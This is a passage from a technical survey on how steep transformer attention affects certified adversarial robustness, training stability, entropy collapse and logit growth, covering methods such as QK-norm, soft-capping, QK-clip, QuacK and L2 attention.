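JaSMin improved accuracy under both attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its first version raised accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 13.1% to 18.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.2 percentage points. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, a large relative increase, but the model still failed on more than 96% of the images.

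Four-step PGD is also a poor measure of robustness. At the same budget of 2/255, the first version of JaSMin scored 32.6% under PGD and 3.6% under AutoAttack. Each AutoAttack success is an actual adversarial image, so at least 29% of the test images withstood PGD but were not robust. Without the penalty, the gap between the two scores was about 25 points, so JaSMin raised apparent robustness (the PGD score) more than the upper limit on true robustness (the AutoAttack score).

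Part of the gain under PGD may come from more peaked attention, since the first version rewards saturation, which weakens gradient-based attacks. None of the attacks targeted attention logits, so we can't tell from these experiments. The Imagenette results are somewhat stronger evidence of a real benefit. The version that favours spread-out attention raised accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 5 points on that dataset, although it lowered accuracy under a simple one-step attack.

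Yudin and colleagues also found that JaSMin considerably lowered the spectral norm of the model's Jacobian at the CIFAR-100 test images. This confirms that the penalty works as designed, but a small local constant doesn't guarantee that the border is far away, as the two-key table shows.

### Edits instead of distances in text

For text, a Euclidean radius around the token vectors may not correspond to any change that a person could make. A language model looks up a fixed vector for each token, and the points between these vectors don't correspond to tokens. If the radius is shorter than the distance from each token's vector to its nearest neighbour, the certificate covers no word substitutions. Inserting a word changes the length of the sequence, so the original and edited inputs belong to different vector spaces.

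The Levenshtein distance is a more natural measure. It is the smallest number of single-character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn one text into another, so "sat" and "seats" are a distance of 2 apart. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that this is a metric, so the definition of a Lipschitz constant still applies. If one edit can change the top class's lead over a rival by at most G, a lead of 2.5G guarantees that two edits or fewer cannot put that rival ahead.

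*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates such a constant for convolutional text classifiers. The layers inside a network produce sequences of vectors, not characters, so the paper uses another distance for them. This distance is the smallest total over all ways of turning one sequence into the other, where inserting or deleting a vector adds its length and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. The product of the layers' constants bounds how much a one-character edit can change the class scores. During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps the whole network's constant at 1.

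This works well for convolutions because each character affects only a few neighbouring outputs. After an insertion, most later outputs just shift by one place, which the alignment doesn't penalise. It doesn't work as well for attention, because every other token can attend strongly to an inserted token, so one insertion can change all of their outputs.

On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the method certified correct predictions for 38.8% of the texts against any single edit and for 13.9% against any two. It runs the network only once and was about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. The certified accuracy is modest, but the guarantees cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements.

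Earlier deterministic verifiers handled only replacements, and usually only those on a list. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that verifiers based on intervals have this limit because they need a range for every entry of the input. If an attacker may replace any character at any position, the range at every position has to include all characters. The resulting box contains every text of that length, even if the attacker may change only one character. Restricting each word to a few synonyms keeps the box small enough to be useful, and researchers have verified transformers this way.

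Certificates of this kind cover only the changes on their lists. Ataei's exact method for one attention head can cover 10²⁰ combinations of synonyms, but not a typing error or an extra word.

*CERT-ED* (2024) certifies robustness to edits through randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among a classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text. Its guarantee for r edits covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The worst mixture is all substitutions, so the method only has to check that case.

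### Certified networks in 2026

The strongest certified image classifiers still avoid attention. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson wanted certified networks to scale as transformers do, but found that attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Their network, LipNeXt, instead moves parts of each token's vector to neighbouring positions. This shift and the network's orthogonal weight matrices preserve lengths exactly, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 1 at any depth.

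The table shows ImageNet results at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. LiResNet and BRONet are convolutional networks.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt leads the best convolutional network by only half a percentage point, with more than twenty times as many parameters. Its advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, where a model trained for that radius reached a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. The guarantees still come with a substantial loss of accuracy, since the ordinary ViT-B in the patch experiments classified 85% of unaltered images correctly. Brau and colleagues add that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, the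 validity of its constant depends on rounding throughout the computation.

No transformer with standard attention has a comparable deterministic certificate for whole images. Ataei's certificates cover only single heads. Newhouse and colleagues trained whole transformers with enforced bounds, but their language model with a bound of 10 predicted the next token with only 21% accuracy. Matching the ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, even a margin of 100 would certify a radius of only about 10⁻²⁶².

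Randomised smoothing, which treats the base model as a black box, can give transformers probabilistic guarantees. For images, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and counts the predictions as votes. Brau and colleagues connect this method to Lipschitz constants. Converting each class's vote share into the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s, however steep the base model is. With s = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is 0.64.

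Averaging over noise replaces a sharp border with a gradual change in the votes, so the guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the transformer. It requires many runs for each input, and because sampling only estimates the vote shares, it holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

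## What steep attention does to training

The size of each weight update depends on gradients, which backpropagation computes by multiplying Jacobians. The softmax Jacobian appears in the gradients of the query and key matrices but not in the gradient of the value matrix.

### Gradients for queries, keys and values

In the two-key example, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to attention's output, and p the weight of the first key. Backpropagation then gives these gradients:

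| Vector | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|
| Value v₁ | pG |
| Query q | βp(1 − p) · (G·(v₁ − v₂)) · (k₁ − k₂) |
| Key k₁ | βp(1 − p) · (G·(v₁ − v₂)) · q |

The softmax contributes the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a tie, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. The value gradient lacks this factor and approaches G as p approaches 1. When a head attends almost entirely to the wrong key, training can therefore still adjust what that key contributes, but the gradient that would shift attention to another key is almost zero.

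*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* proves matching bounds for a whole attention head. A small change in the query matrix can change the head's output by at most

‖V‖ ‖K‖ ‖X‖³ · maxᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖ / √dₖ

times as much, where X is the matrix of tokens and Jᵢ the softmax Jacobian for query i. The bound for the key matrix has ‖Q‖ in place of ‖K‖. For the value matrix, the bound is ‖P‖‖X‖, where P is the matrix of attention weights. In ViT-L, Yudin and colleagues found that query and key gradients, after division by ‖X‖³, correlated with their estimate of the largest softmax Jacobian norm across 1,000 ImageNet images.

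The query and key bounds approach zero when every query's attention is one-hot. Under uniform attention, the softmax factor only falls to 1/n, which ‖X‖³ can offset. The exact query term contains the covariance of the tokens under the attention weights. For orthogonal tokens of length R, this covariance has norm R²/n, but for tokens in random directions it levels off near R²/d once n is well above the width d, so uniform attention weakens these gradients only to a limited extent.

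One-hot attention also makes the gradients noisier. For the two-key slopes tabulated earlier, the mean is the same at β = 10 and β = 100, but the root mean square rises from 0.9 to 2.9. At β = 100, most of the training signal comes from the few inputs where the two keys' scores nearly tie. Only 4.6% of inputs have a slope above 1, so about two in five batches of 20 contain no such input.

### Curvature and the size of a step

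A gradient step relies on the slope staying roughly the same along the way. The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes. Suppose training adjusts the gap w directly, and the loss is linear in attention's output, so that it varies like σ(βw). The second derivative is

β²σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ).

The factor multiplying β² is at most 1/(6√3), or about 0.096, in absolute value. It reaches this maximum when the favoured key has about 79% of the weight, and it is zero when the keys are tied, where the slope is largest.

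If the curvature never exceeds λ, a gradient step with learning rate η below 2/λ can't increase the loss. In a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so when η is above 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last. With λ = 0.096β², the limit on η is about 20.8/β².

| β | Largest curvature | Learning-rate limit | Curvature at a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
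| 1 | 0.096 | 20.8 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.21 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 962 | 0.0021 | 0.00002 |

The learning-rate limit in the third column covers the worst case. At β = 100, a much larger learning rate works as long as every example stays away from a tie, and training can run smoothly for a long time before one drifts into the steep band. The loss on a single example of this kind has no minimum, because w can keep growing. The limit starts to matter when several examples pull the same weight in opposite directions. A squared-error loss adds the square of the slope to the curvature. This extra term is at most β²/16, so it also scales with β².

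### Why the logits grow

In a real layer, the query and key matrices take the place of β. Suppose the logit gap is u = abm, where a is a query weight, b a key weight and m a fixed difference between two tokens. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. If the first key is the right one, increasing either weight lowers the loss and also strengthens the other weight's gradient.

With a = b and very small steps, the gap grows at a rate proportional to u·p(1 − p). Growth is fastest when the favoured key has 82% of the weight. At u = 10 it is about 500 times slower than at this peak, because attention has become nearly one-hot. Ordinary gradient descent therefore slows this loop, although no finite gap is optimal.

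Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, weakens the slowing effect of small gradients. It rescales gradients by their recent size, so a gradient that has shrunk 500-fold can still produce a step of nearly the usual size. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues also proved that an idealised Adam update has a large spectral norm in wide matrices, in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023). If the variance of the gradient noise equals the squared mean gradient, the norm is at least about 20 for a matrix of width 768. At a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand identical updates would add about 20 to the matrix's norm.

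### Entropy collapse

Attention entropy measures how widely a query spreads its attention. It is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero for one-hot attention and ln n for uniform attention. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues tracked it while training transformers for images, speech and text, and found that it often fell sharply when training became unstable. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned Vision Transformer, entropy dropped to nearly zero and training diverged. In a translation model with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, two of three runs diverged. Their attention entropy collapsed, but their gradients did not vanish severely.

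They also proved a lower bound on entropy that depends on s = ‖A‖‖X‖². For large s, the bound is roughly n·s·exp(−s). With n = 1,000 tokens, the lowest possible entropy is 6.4 at s = 5, 0.48 at s = 10 and 0.00004 at s = 20, compared with a maximum of 6.9. The bound is tight for some inputs, but it only limits how far entropy could fall. With tokens of length √512 and ‖A‖ = 1, s is at least 512, so the bound is almost zero even for many layers whose entropy never collapses.

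Zhai and colleagues tested for a causal link by suddenly raising β tenfold while training ViT-B on ImageNet. In the two-key calculation, this increase raises the largest curvature a hundredfold. The team measured sharpness, the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

- At epoch 10, during the initial period of rising learning rates, entropy in the first block fell to nearly zero. Sharpness passed the threshold for stable training, and training became unstable.
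- At epoch 50, entropy fell less and sharpness stayed below the threshold. The model recovered, but ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed run.

This experiment raises β directly, so it shows that sudden sharpening can destabilise training. It doesn't isolate entropy as the cause, because raising β also enlarges the gradients near ties. Zhai and colleagues call the causal relationship unclear. They also controlled the spectral norms of the weight matrices in another eight training settings, and all eight converged, including seven that had previously diverged. That change affected every linear layer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention either.

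Entropy collapse tended to occur alongside large gradients in these experiments, even though one-hot attention makes the typical query and key gradient small. Near-ties between attention scores may explain this, because in the two-key example a few of them can produce very large gradients while most inputs produce almost none.

### Too flat or too peaked at the start

Attention can also be too peaked before training begins. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) calculates when this happens for random initial weights and long sequences.

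Suppose the n logits of a query are independent normal variables with standard deviation s. The expected value of exp(z) comes mostly from logits near s², while the largest of the n logits is about s√(2 ln n). If s² is smaller, many tokens have logits in the important range, and attention spreads over them. If s² is larger, no token gets that far, and the few highest logits take most of the weight. The change happens at

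s = √(2 ln n),

or about 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 5.3 for a million. The critical variance therefore grows like log n. Similar tokens raise the threshold, because the part of the logits that they share cancels in the softmax.

Below the threshold, attention is nearly uniform, so every output is close to the average of all tokens. Repeating this over many layers makes all tokens alike, which Giorlandino and Goldt call rank collapse. Strong residual connections prevent it. Above the threshold, each query attends to a few tokens favoured by the random initial weights, an entropy collapse that residual connections don't fix. At twice the threshold, each query's squared attention weights add up to 0.5 on average, as if it attended equally to two tokens.

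Giorlandino and Goldt found that query and key gradients vanish below the threshold in the limit of long sequences, and in practice below about half the threshold. For orthogonal tokens in this limit, the average sum of squared entries of the softmax Jacobian is y(1 − y)/3, where y is the average sum of squared attention weights. It is zero below the threshold, largest at twice the threshold, and close to zero again for one-hot attention. Small initial weights still work because token embeddings receive gradients through the residual connections from the first step, and these updates break up the symmetric arrangement of tokens that made the query and key gradients vanish.

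To test the theory, they trained a 60-layer BERT-style model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, from two initialisations in each regime. Models that started in either kind of collapse failed to learn. Because they chose the initial weights deliberately, this is evidence that overly peaked attention at the start prevents learning. It is weaker evidence about models that start with ordinary logits. Dividing by √dₖ is meant to give the logits a standard deviation of about 1, well below the threshold, so such a model reaches peaked attention only if its logits grow during training.

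### Attention collapse in value functions

In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts how much reward will follow an action. Training compares each prediction with a target, which is the reward received plus the model's own prediction for the next step, so prediction errors can feed back into the targets. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers trained this way on recorded data from simulated robot tasks. Each number describing the state or action was one token.

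On five tasks that involve moving two cubes, the average success rate fell from 46% with 0.4 million parameters to 6% with 26 million. In the larger models, attention entropy was also lower, and the predicted values changed abruptly between nearby inputs. These observations alone show only correlations across model sizes.

Dong and colleagues then added a loss term that steers each layer's entropy towards a target. With this method, performance across 25 tasks improved by 43% from the smallest to the largest model, while performance with earlier methods fell by 10.6% on average. Removing only the entropy term when training the 26-million-parameter model caused a large drop in success. A fixed reward for high entropy, without a target, helped less.

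These results are good evidence that overly peaked attention hurts this kind of model. The evidence about smoothness is weaker, because Dong and colleagues compared plots of the value surfaces and did not vary smoothness on its own. The models also failed by performing poorly on the task, which can happen without the loss diverging.

### Low-precision collapse through queries and keys

Models trained with 16-bit numbers sometimes learn normally for a long time and then fail abruptly. Qiu and Yao traced one such failure to rounding errors in the backward pass of FlashAttention, a method that computes attention in small blocks to save memory. The errors shared a structure, so they added up instead of cancelling. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, reproduced the failure in GPT-2 small with a version of FlashAttention that stores its running totals in bfloat16.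 All six runs collapsed after 700 to 1,400 steps. With 32-bit totals, which standard implementations use, neither of two runs collapsed in 4,900 steps.

Xie and colleagues computed both a faulty and a clean gradient at every step to find out how error leads to collapse. They used the clean gradient for one part of the network and the faulty one everywhere else.

| Part with clean gradients | GPT-2 small | With rotary positions | 350 million parameters | LLaMA-style |
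|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 collapsed | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Queries and keys | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Feedforward blocks | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

Errors that started outside attention could also make the query matrix grow rapidly. Rounding the weight gradients of the feedforward blocks or value matrices to four bits had this effect, and all four runs collapsed. Four matching runs with normalised queries and keys did not collapse.

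The rounding error mattered because it kept pushing in the same direction, so it could build up over many steps, much as the learning signal does. In one set of runs, the original error caused collapse with all five random seeds. Scrambling its signs without changing its size prevented collapse in all four runs, and random noise of the same size caused no collapse in two runs.

In the most direct test of whether growth in the query and key matrices causes collapse, Xie and colleagues removed the part of each update along the three leading singular directions of those matrices, then restored the update's original length. The largest singular value of the query matrix stayed between 11.1 and 15.4, and none of the four runs collapsed in 15,900 steps. In four control runs, with the same amount removed from other directions, that value reached 237 to 491, and two of the runs collapsed in that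 time. Four more control runs on a longer schedule all collapsed.

Growth in particular query and key directions causes training to fail, but large query and key matrices are not enough to cause it. Healthy and failing runs had overlapping singular values, and models with normalised queries and keys stayed stable while their matrices kept growing. The gradient through large logits also seems to matter. Capping the logits rescued training only when the backward pass included the cap's derivative, which reduces the gradient that reaches the queries and keys through very large logits. The feedback loop between the logits and the query and key matrices is therefore a more likely cause than peaked attention weights alone.

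The experiments establish a cause for this kind of collapse, but ordinary training runs may diverge for other reasons. The faults were introduced deliberately, the models had at most about 350 million parameters, and training did not use weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights a little at each step.

### Detecting trouble before the loss rises

The largest attention logit would be a natural warning signal, but production versions of FlashAttention never store the full matrix of logits, so reading the largest one requires changing the software or repeating the computation. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at weight updates instead, because a persistent error should push many updates in the same few directions, even while the accumulated weights still look normal.

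One experiment truncated numbers in FlashAttention's backward pass while training a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, of which each token uses 1 billion. The stable rank of a weight update measures how many directions share the change. By step 15,000 of the run with the most severe truncation, the stable rank of updates over 500 steps had fallen to 51% of the fault-free run's value, while that of the weights themselves was still at 96%. The loss was still falling then and began to rise only near step 19,000.

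With a milder fault, the loss began to rise near step 36,000. A thousand steps earlier, a related measure of spread was lower than in the fault-free run, by 16.6% for the query and key updates and by 25.8% for the resulting change in the product of the two matrices. The change in the product is more informative because the logits depend on the query and key matrices only through their product.

This method works only with a fault-free run for comparison, because healthy updates can also concentrate in a few directions. Xie and colleagues could not tell healthy runs from failing ones by the consistency of query and key updates, so they sampled logits on four test sequences every 50 to 200 steps. In one run, the average of each query's largest logit passed their threshold of 30 at least 1,500 steps before the collapse, while the loss was still normal. Switching on query-key normalisation at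 that point prevented the collapse.

The softmax in an expert router can saturate too. When Huang and colleagues trained without a term that balances the experts' workloads, higher learning rates made router entropy fall earlier and further. With the attention fault, router entropy was within 0.6% of normal at step 15,000, so comparing the router and attention signals can help show which component has the problem.

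### When fewer keys make training faster

Attending to only a few tokens can speed up training. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary attention with top-k attention, which keeps only the k highest logits of each query. With k = 5, top-k attention reached 95% training accuracy sooner on seven of eight small symbolic tasks. It needed 121 epochs instead of 167 on ListOps, which involves nested operations on lists, and 6 instead of 53 on Even Pairs. On the eighth task, all methods learned very quickly. Restricting attention to a fixed window or block gave no consistent benefit.

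Ram and colleagues attribute the benefit of top-k attention to the smaller range of logits that enter the softmax. If the top five logits lie between 8 and 10 and the others go down to −10, keeping only the top five reduces the range from 20 to 2. Their convergence bound depends on the loss's Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights, which is smaller when this range is smaller. Attention to five keys with similar logits is sparse but not close to one-hot. The model's output can still jump when the fifth and sixth logits tie, as in expert routing.

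The result of this intervention on the attention pattern is evidence against a simple rule that concentrated attention harms training. Each task had only 5,000 training examples and sequences of at most 600 tokens, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

### Functions that depend on many positions

Some functions are hard to learn because they depend on every token. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies functions of n bits, where each bit is one token. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the average number of bits that change the answer when flipped one at a time.

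| Function | Output | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of ones is even | n |
| MAJORITY | Whether more than half the bits are ones | about √n |
| FIRST | The first bit | 1 |

Transformers can represent PARITY but have trouble learning it on long inputs. Without LayerNorm, and with fixed weights, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the input length. So for every bit to keep its influence, a transformer needs larger weights or a LayerNorm that magnifies very small differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that for PARITY with fixed weights, the average squared magnification must grow at least as fast as √n, up to logarithmic factors.

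A small random change to a transformer's weights usually changes this magnification a lot and removes most of the sensitivity. For a function with outputs 1 and −1, the resulting average squared change in output is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, for long enough inputs and wide enough models. For PARITY this lower bound is nearly 1, however small the change in the weights. A model that computes PARITY on long inputs must therefore be in a very sharp minimum of the loss.

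Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, but was orders of magnitude lower and changed little for MAJORITY and FIRST. During training on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. When the model wrote out the parity after each bit, every step depended on only two values, and sharpness stayed low even at a length of about 300.

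Of these functions, FIRST is the closest to attention that picks out one item. It needs logits that grow with log n, but its average sensitivity is low, so the theorem predicts no sharp minimum. PARITY has a sharp minimum because it depends on many positions at once, which requires a steep LayerNorm. The theorem applies only to very long inputs and models without a mask, and it describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes through it.

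Later work is consistent with the argument but tests it only indirectly. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a study by Vasudeva and colleagues that looked beyond yes-or-no functions and found that lower sensitivity correlates with flatter minima and better robustness. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) uses the argument to explain why writing out intermediate steps helps with PARITY. In Ram and colleagues' experiments, full attention fitted all the training examples for 40-bit PARITY but did no better than guessing on new ones. Top-k attention learned the training examples faster but generalised no better.

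## Ways to limit the steepness of attention

The upper bounds on an attention layer's steepness grow with the size of its logits and the lengths of its values. Most methods in use limit only the logits, or the weights that produce them, because they are meant to keep training stable. These methods leave attention without a global Lipschitz constant. Other methods change the formula for attention so that it provably has one.

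### Normalising queries and keys

Query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, applies RMSNorm to every query and key before the dot product. A query q with dₖ entries becomes

q / √(‖q‖²/dₖ + ε),

and each key changes in the same way. Queries and keys then have length at most √dₖ, so after the usual division by √dₖ every logit lies between −√dₖ and √dₖ, however large the weight matrices are. For dₖ = 64, the limit is 8. Xie and colleagues normalise before the rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Rotation preserves length, so the limit still holds.

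Many implementations then multiply each entry by a learned gain. With gains gᵢ for queries and hᵢ for keys, the limit becomes √dₖ times the largest |gᵢhᵢ|, and the gains can grow without bound. Larger gains let a head select more sharply. If all other keys are at right angles to the query, a limit of 8 lets the target key get 90% of the weight with up to 331 other keys present. Raising every gain from 1 to √2 doubles the limit to 16, which raises that number to nearly a million.

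Bounded logits don't make the layer Lipschitz. In the earlier example with one-dimensional tokens 0, r and −r, the derivative of the first output was (2r² + 1)/3. With QK-norm without gains, it becomes about (2r/√ε + 1)/3, because normalisation is steep at the zero query and the values are as far apart as before. The derivative still grows without limit as r increases. With r = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, it is about 67,000, ten times the derivative without QK-norm.

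QK-norm adds two normalisations per layer, which slow training somewhat. In *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025), training was about 10% faster without them. QK-norm also doesn't suit multi-head latent attention, because it needs the full keys. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by storing keys and values in compressed form, and it avoids computing the full keys when the model generates text.

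### Growing gains in Kumo Tabular

NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular models predict one column of a table from the others after reading some labelled rows. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned factors multiplying the attention logits grew too large in long training runs and large models. Without QK-norm, this growth preceded sudden jumps in the gradient and the loss. With QK-norm and learned gains, training was more stable, but in one layer the gains and a separate learned query scale kept growing. The loss barely changed, and the gradient rose only later.

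Qu and colleagues removed the gains and the query scale. The released models use QK-norm without gains, and each head has one learned coefficient, which weight decay pulls towards zero. The coefficient multiplies a factor that grows with the number of keys.

The length-dependent factor offsets softmax's tendency to spread weight over a longer input. *Spread Too Thin* (2026) calculates the logit multiplier that keeps the top key's weight unchanged when each rival key is replaced by k copies with the same logit. The multiplier lies between 1 + ln k/g₁ and 1 + ln k/g₂, where g₁ is the top key's lead over the rivals' softmax-weighted average logit and g₂ is its lead over the strongest rival. If g₁ is 8 and g₂ is 4, ten times as many rivals require a multiplier between 1.29 and 1.58.

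The new design was stable in classification, but weight decay doesn't set a hard limit. When Qu and colleagues trained regression models in bfloat16, the mean coefficient in one layer grew to about 30 times its value under FP16, another 16-bit format, and predictions got worse. They used FP16 for the first stage of those models. Their ablation also changed the normalisation, length scaling and weight decay together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the gains.

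They suspect a feedback loop involving the size of attention's output. Spread-out attention averages many value vectors that partly cancel, while peaked attention passes on a single value vector at full length. For example, the average of 100 vectors of length 1 in random directions has a length of about 0.1. If a larger output lowers the loss, training favours larger logits, which make attention more peaked and the output larger still. Normalising the output stabilised development runs but lowered accuracy in short tests, so the released models don't use it.

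### Normalising only the keys

QK-norm without per-token scales gives all queries in a head the same maximum sharpness. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) normalises only the keys, to length 1, and omits the division by √dₖ. The logit is then ‖q‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between query and key. A key's original length therefore no longer affects its attention weight, and each query's length acts as the inverse temperature for that query's softmax. The formula does not limit query length, but it stayed stable during training.

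A small Vision Transformer, ViT-Tiny, reached these accuracies on ImageNet, averaged over three runs:

| Attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6% |
| Keys normalised (QUEST) | 73.4% |
| Queries normalised | 72.7% |
| Both normalised, one learned scale per head | 72.5% |
| Both normalised, learned gains shared by all heads in a layer | 71.6% |

With the same training recipe, the larger ViT-B and ViT-L crashed under standard attention. With QUEST, both trained without crashing and reached 79.7% and 74.9%, compared with 79.0% and 72.5% for QK-norm. Letting sharpness vary between tokens therefore seems useful, at least for images. The evidence for language is weaker. In a model with 90 million parameters, QUEST lowered test perplexity from 28.9 to 28.5, and QK-norm to 28.6.

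Govindarajan and colleagues also attacked ViT-Tiny. QUEST raised accuracy from 43.7% to 45.3% under PGD and from 26.6% to 27.3% under AutoAttack. Part of this small gain comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered images.

### Capping logits and weights

Three other methods act on the logits themselves or on the query and key matrices Q and K.

| Method | Rule | What it guarantees | What can still grow |
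|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-capping | Replace each logit z by c · tanh(z/c) | Every logit lies between −c and c | Q and K |
| σReparam | Replace each weight matrix W by γW/‖W‖, with a learned number γ | The spectral norm equals the size of γ | γ |
| QK-clip | If a head's largest logit S exceeds a threshold τ, multiply its Q and K by √(τ/S) after the step | The same token vectors now give a largest logit of τ | Logits on other tokens and after later steps |

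Soft-capping leaves small logits nearly unchanged but compresses large ones. With c = 50, logits of 100 and 120 become 48.2 and 49.2, so a margin of 20 shrinks to about 1. The slope of the cap also shrinks at large logits, which weakens the gradient that would make Q and K grow further. Because the cap applies to every logit, the software that computes attention has to support it.

σReparam is the method that Zhai and colleagues used in the eight training settings that all converged. If the tokens have radius R, the logits can't exceed |γ_Qγ_K|R²/√dₖ. With R² = 512, dₖ = 64 and both factors equal to 1, that is 64. Like the gains in QK-norm, the factors are learned, so this isn't a limit fixed in advance. The method also has to estimate the spectral norm throughout training.

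Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using QK-clip, which shrinks a head's query and key weight matrices when its largest logit exceeds a threshold. Logits are bilinear in the queries and keys, so if the largest logit is 400 and the threshold is 100, QK-clip halves both matrices to divide the logits by four. It doesn't change heads below the threshold or add anything to the finished model. During training, however, it needs the largest logit in every head, which standard fast attention software doesn't output.

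Xie and colleagues limit the logits without reading them. They use the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, which is the length of the longest query times the length of the longest key, divided by √dₖ. When the bound exceeds the threshold, they shrink the queries and keys until it no longer does. This keeps every logit within the threshold however the vectors are aligned, but it can also shrink logits that were already within it. Suppose the longest query and key both have length 40 and dₖ is 64. The bound is then 200, so a threshold of 100 halves every logit even if the largest is only 20.

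A large logit also doesn't prove that attention is steep or unstable. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits of up to about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the largest logit was above 100 in 26 to 28 heads. These heads attend mainly to attention sinks, and learned constants added to their queries and keys produce the large logits. During further training, the largest logit stayed within 1% of its original value. Clipping at 100 would have rescaled about 27 heads that were working as intended, so the paper's clipping baseline sets a separate threshold for each head, 10% above its largest logit in the first ten steps.

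Adding the same number to all of a query's logits doesn't change its attention weights, so the logit margin is more informative than the largest logit. None of the three methods bounds the margin directly.

Open models use different methods. Anson and Aitchison cite Google's Gemma 2 for soft-capping. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) adopts RMSNorm inside attention from Gemma 3, the successor to Gemma 2. Kimi K2 used clipping, and Kumo Tabular uses QK-norm without gains.

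### Limiting how fast logits change

Anson and Aitchison leave the size of the logits free and limit how much they can change in one step. If training changes Q by ΔQ and K by ΔK, the product KᵀQ changes by

KᵀΔQ + ΔKᵀQ + ΔKᵀΔQ.

A large K therefore magnifies every update to Q, and a large Q magnifies every update to K. The QuacK method sets the learning rate of Q proportional to 1/‖K‖ and that of K proportional to 1/‖Q‖. If the optimiser's steps have bounded size before multiplication by the learning rate, the first two terms stay bounded however large the matrices become. The third term is also bounded if neither norm approaches zero. Logits can still grow over many steps, but large weights no longer make them grow faster.

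Anson and Aitchison trained models with about a billion parameters for 5,000 steps, using the optimiser Muon, which gives the singular values of each weight update roughly the same size. All methods performed similarly at the lowest learning rate, 0.0003, but higher learning rates gave lower losses. QK-clip was unstable at 0.03, where QuacK remained stable. With ordinary attention, QuacK did slightly worse than QK-norm. With latent attention, QuacK beat every other method that is practical for generating text.

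Smaller fixed learning rates for Q and K also kept training stable but gave higher losses than QuacK, which supports adjusting the rates as the weights grow. QuacK computes the norms of Q and K before every step but leaves the model unchanged. The runs covered only about a billion tokens, too few to reveal an instability that develops slowly.

### Attention built on distances

Kim and colleagues changed attention so that it has a global Lipschitz constant. Their L2 attention replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance,

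logit = −‖Qx − Ky‖²/√dₖ,

and requires Q = K. The value matrix then has to include the factor QᵀQ/√dₖ, which the proof needs.

L2 attention with Q = K removes the steep point in the example with tokens 0, r and −r. The zero token's distance to itself is zero, so the other two tokens get weights that shrink exponentially with r² instead of equal shares. With all learned weights equal to 1, the derivative of the first output with respect to its own token is (exp(r²) + 4r²)/(exp(r²) + 2), which never exceeds 1.65. If Q and K could differ, a token's own key might also be far from its query. Two distant keys could then be equally far from the query, and the slope could again grow without limit.

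For several heads, the Euclidean constant is at most

√(n/dₖ) · (4φ⁻¹(n − 1) + 1) · √(Σ‖Q_h‖²‖V_h‖²) · ‖W_O‖,

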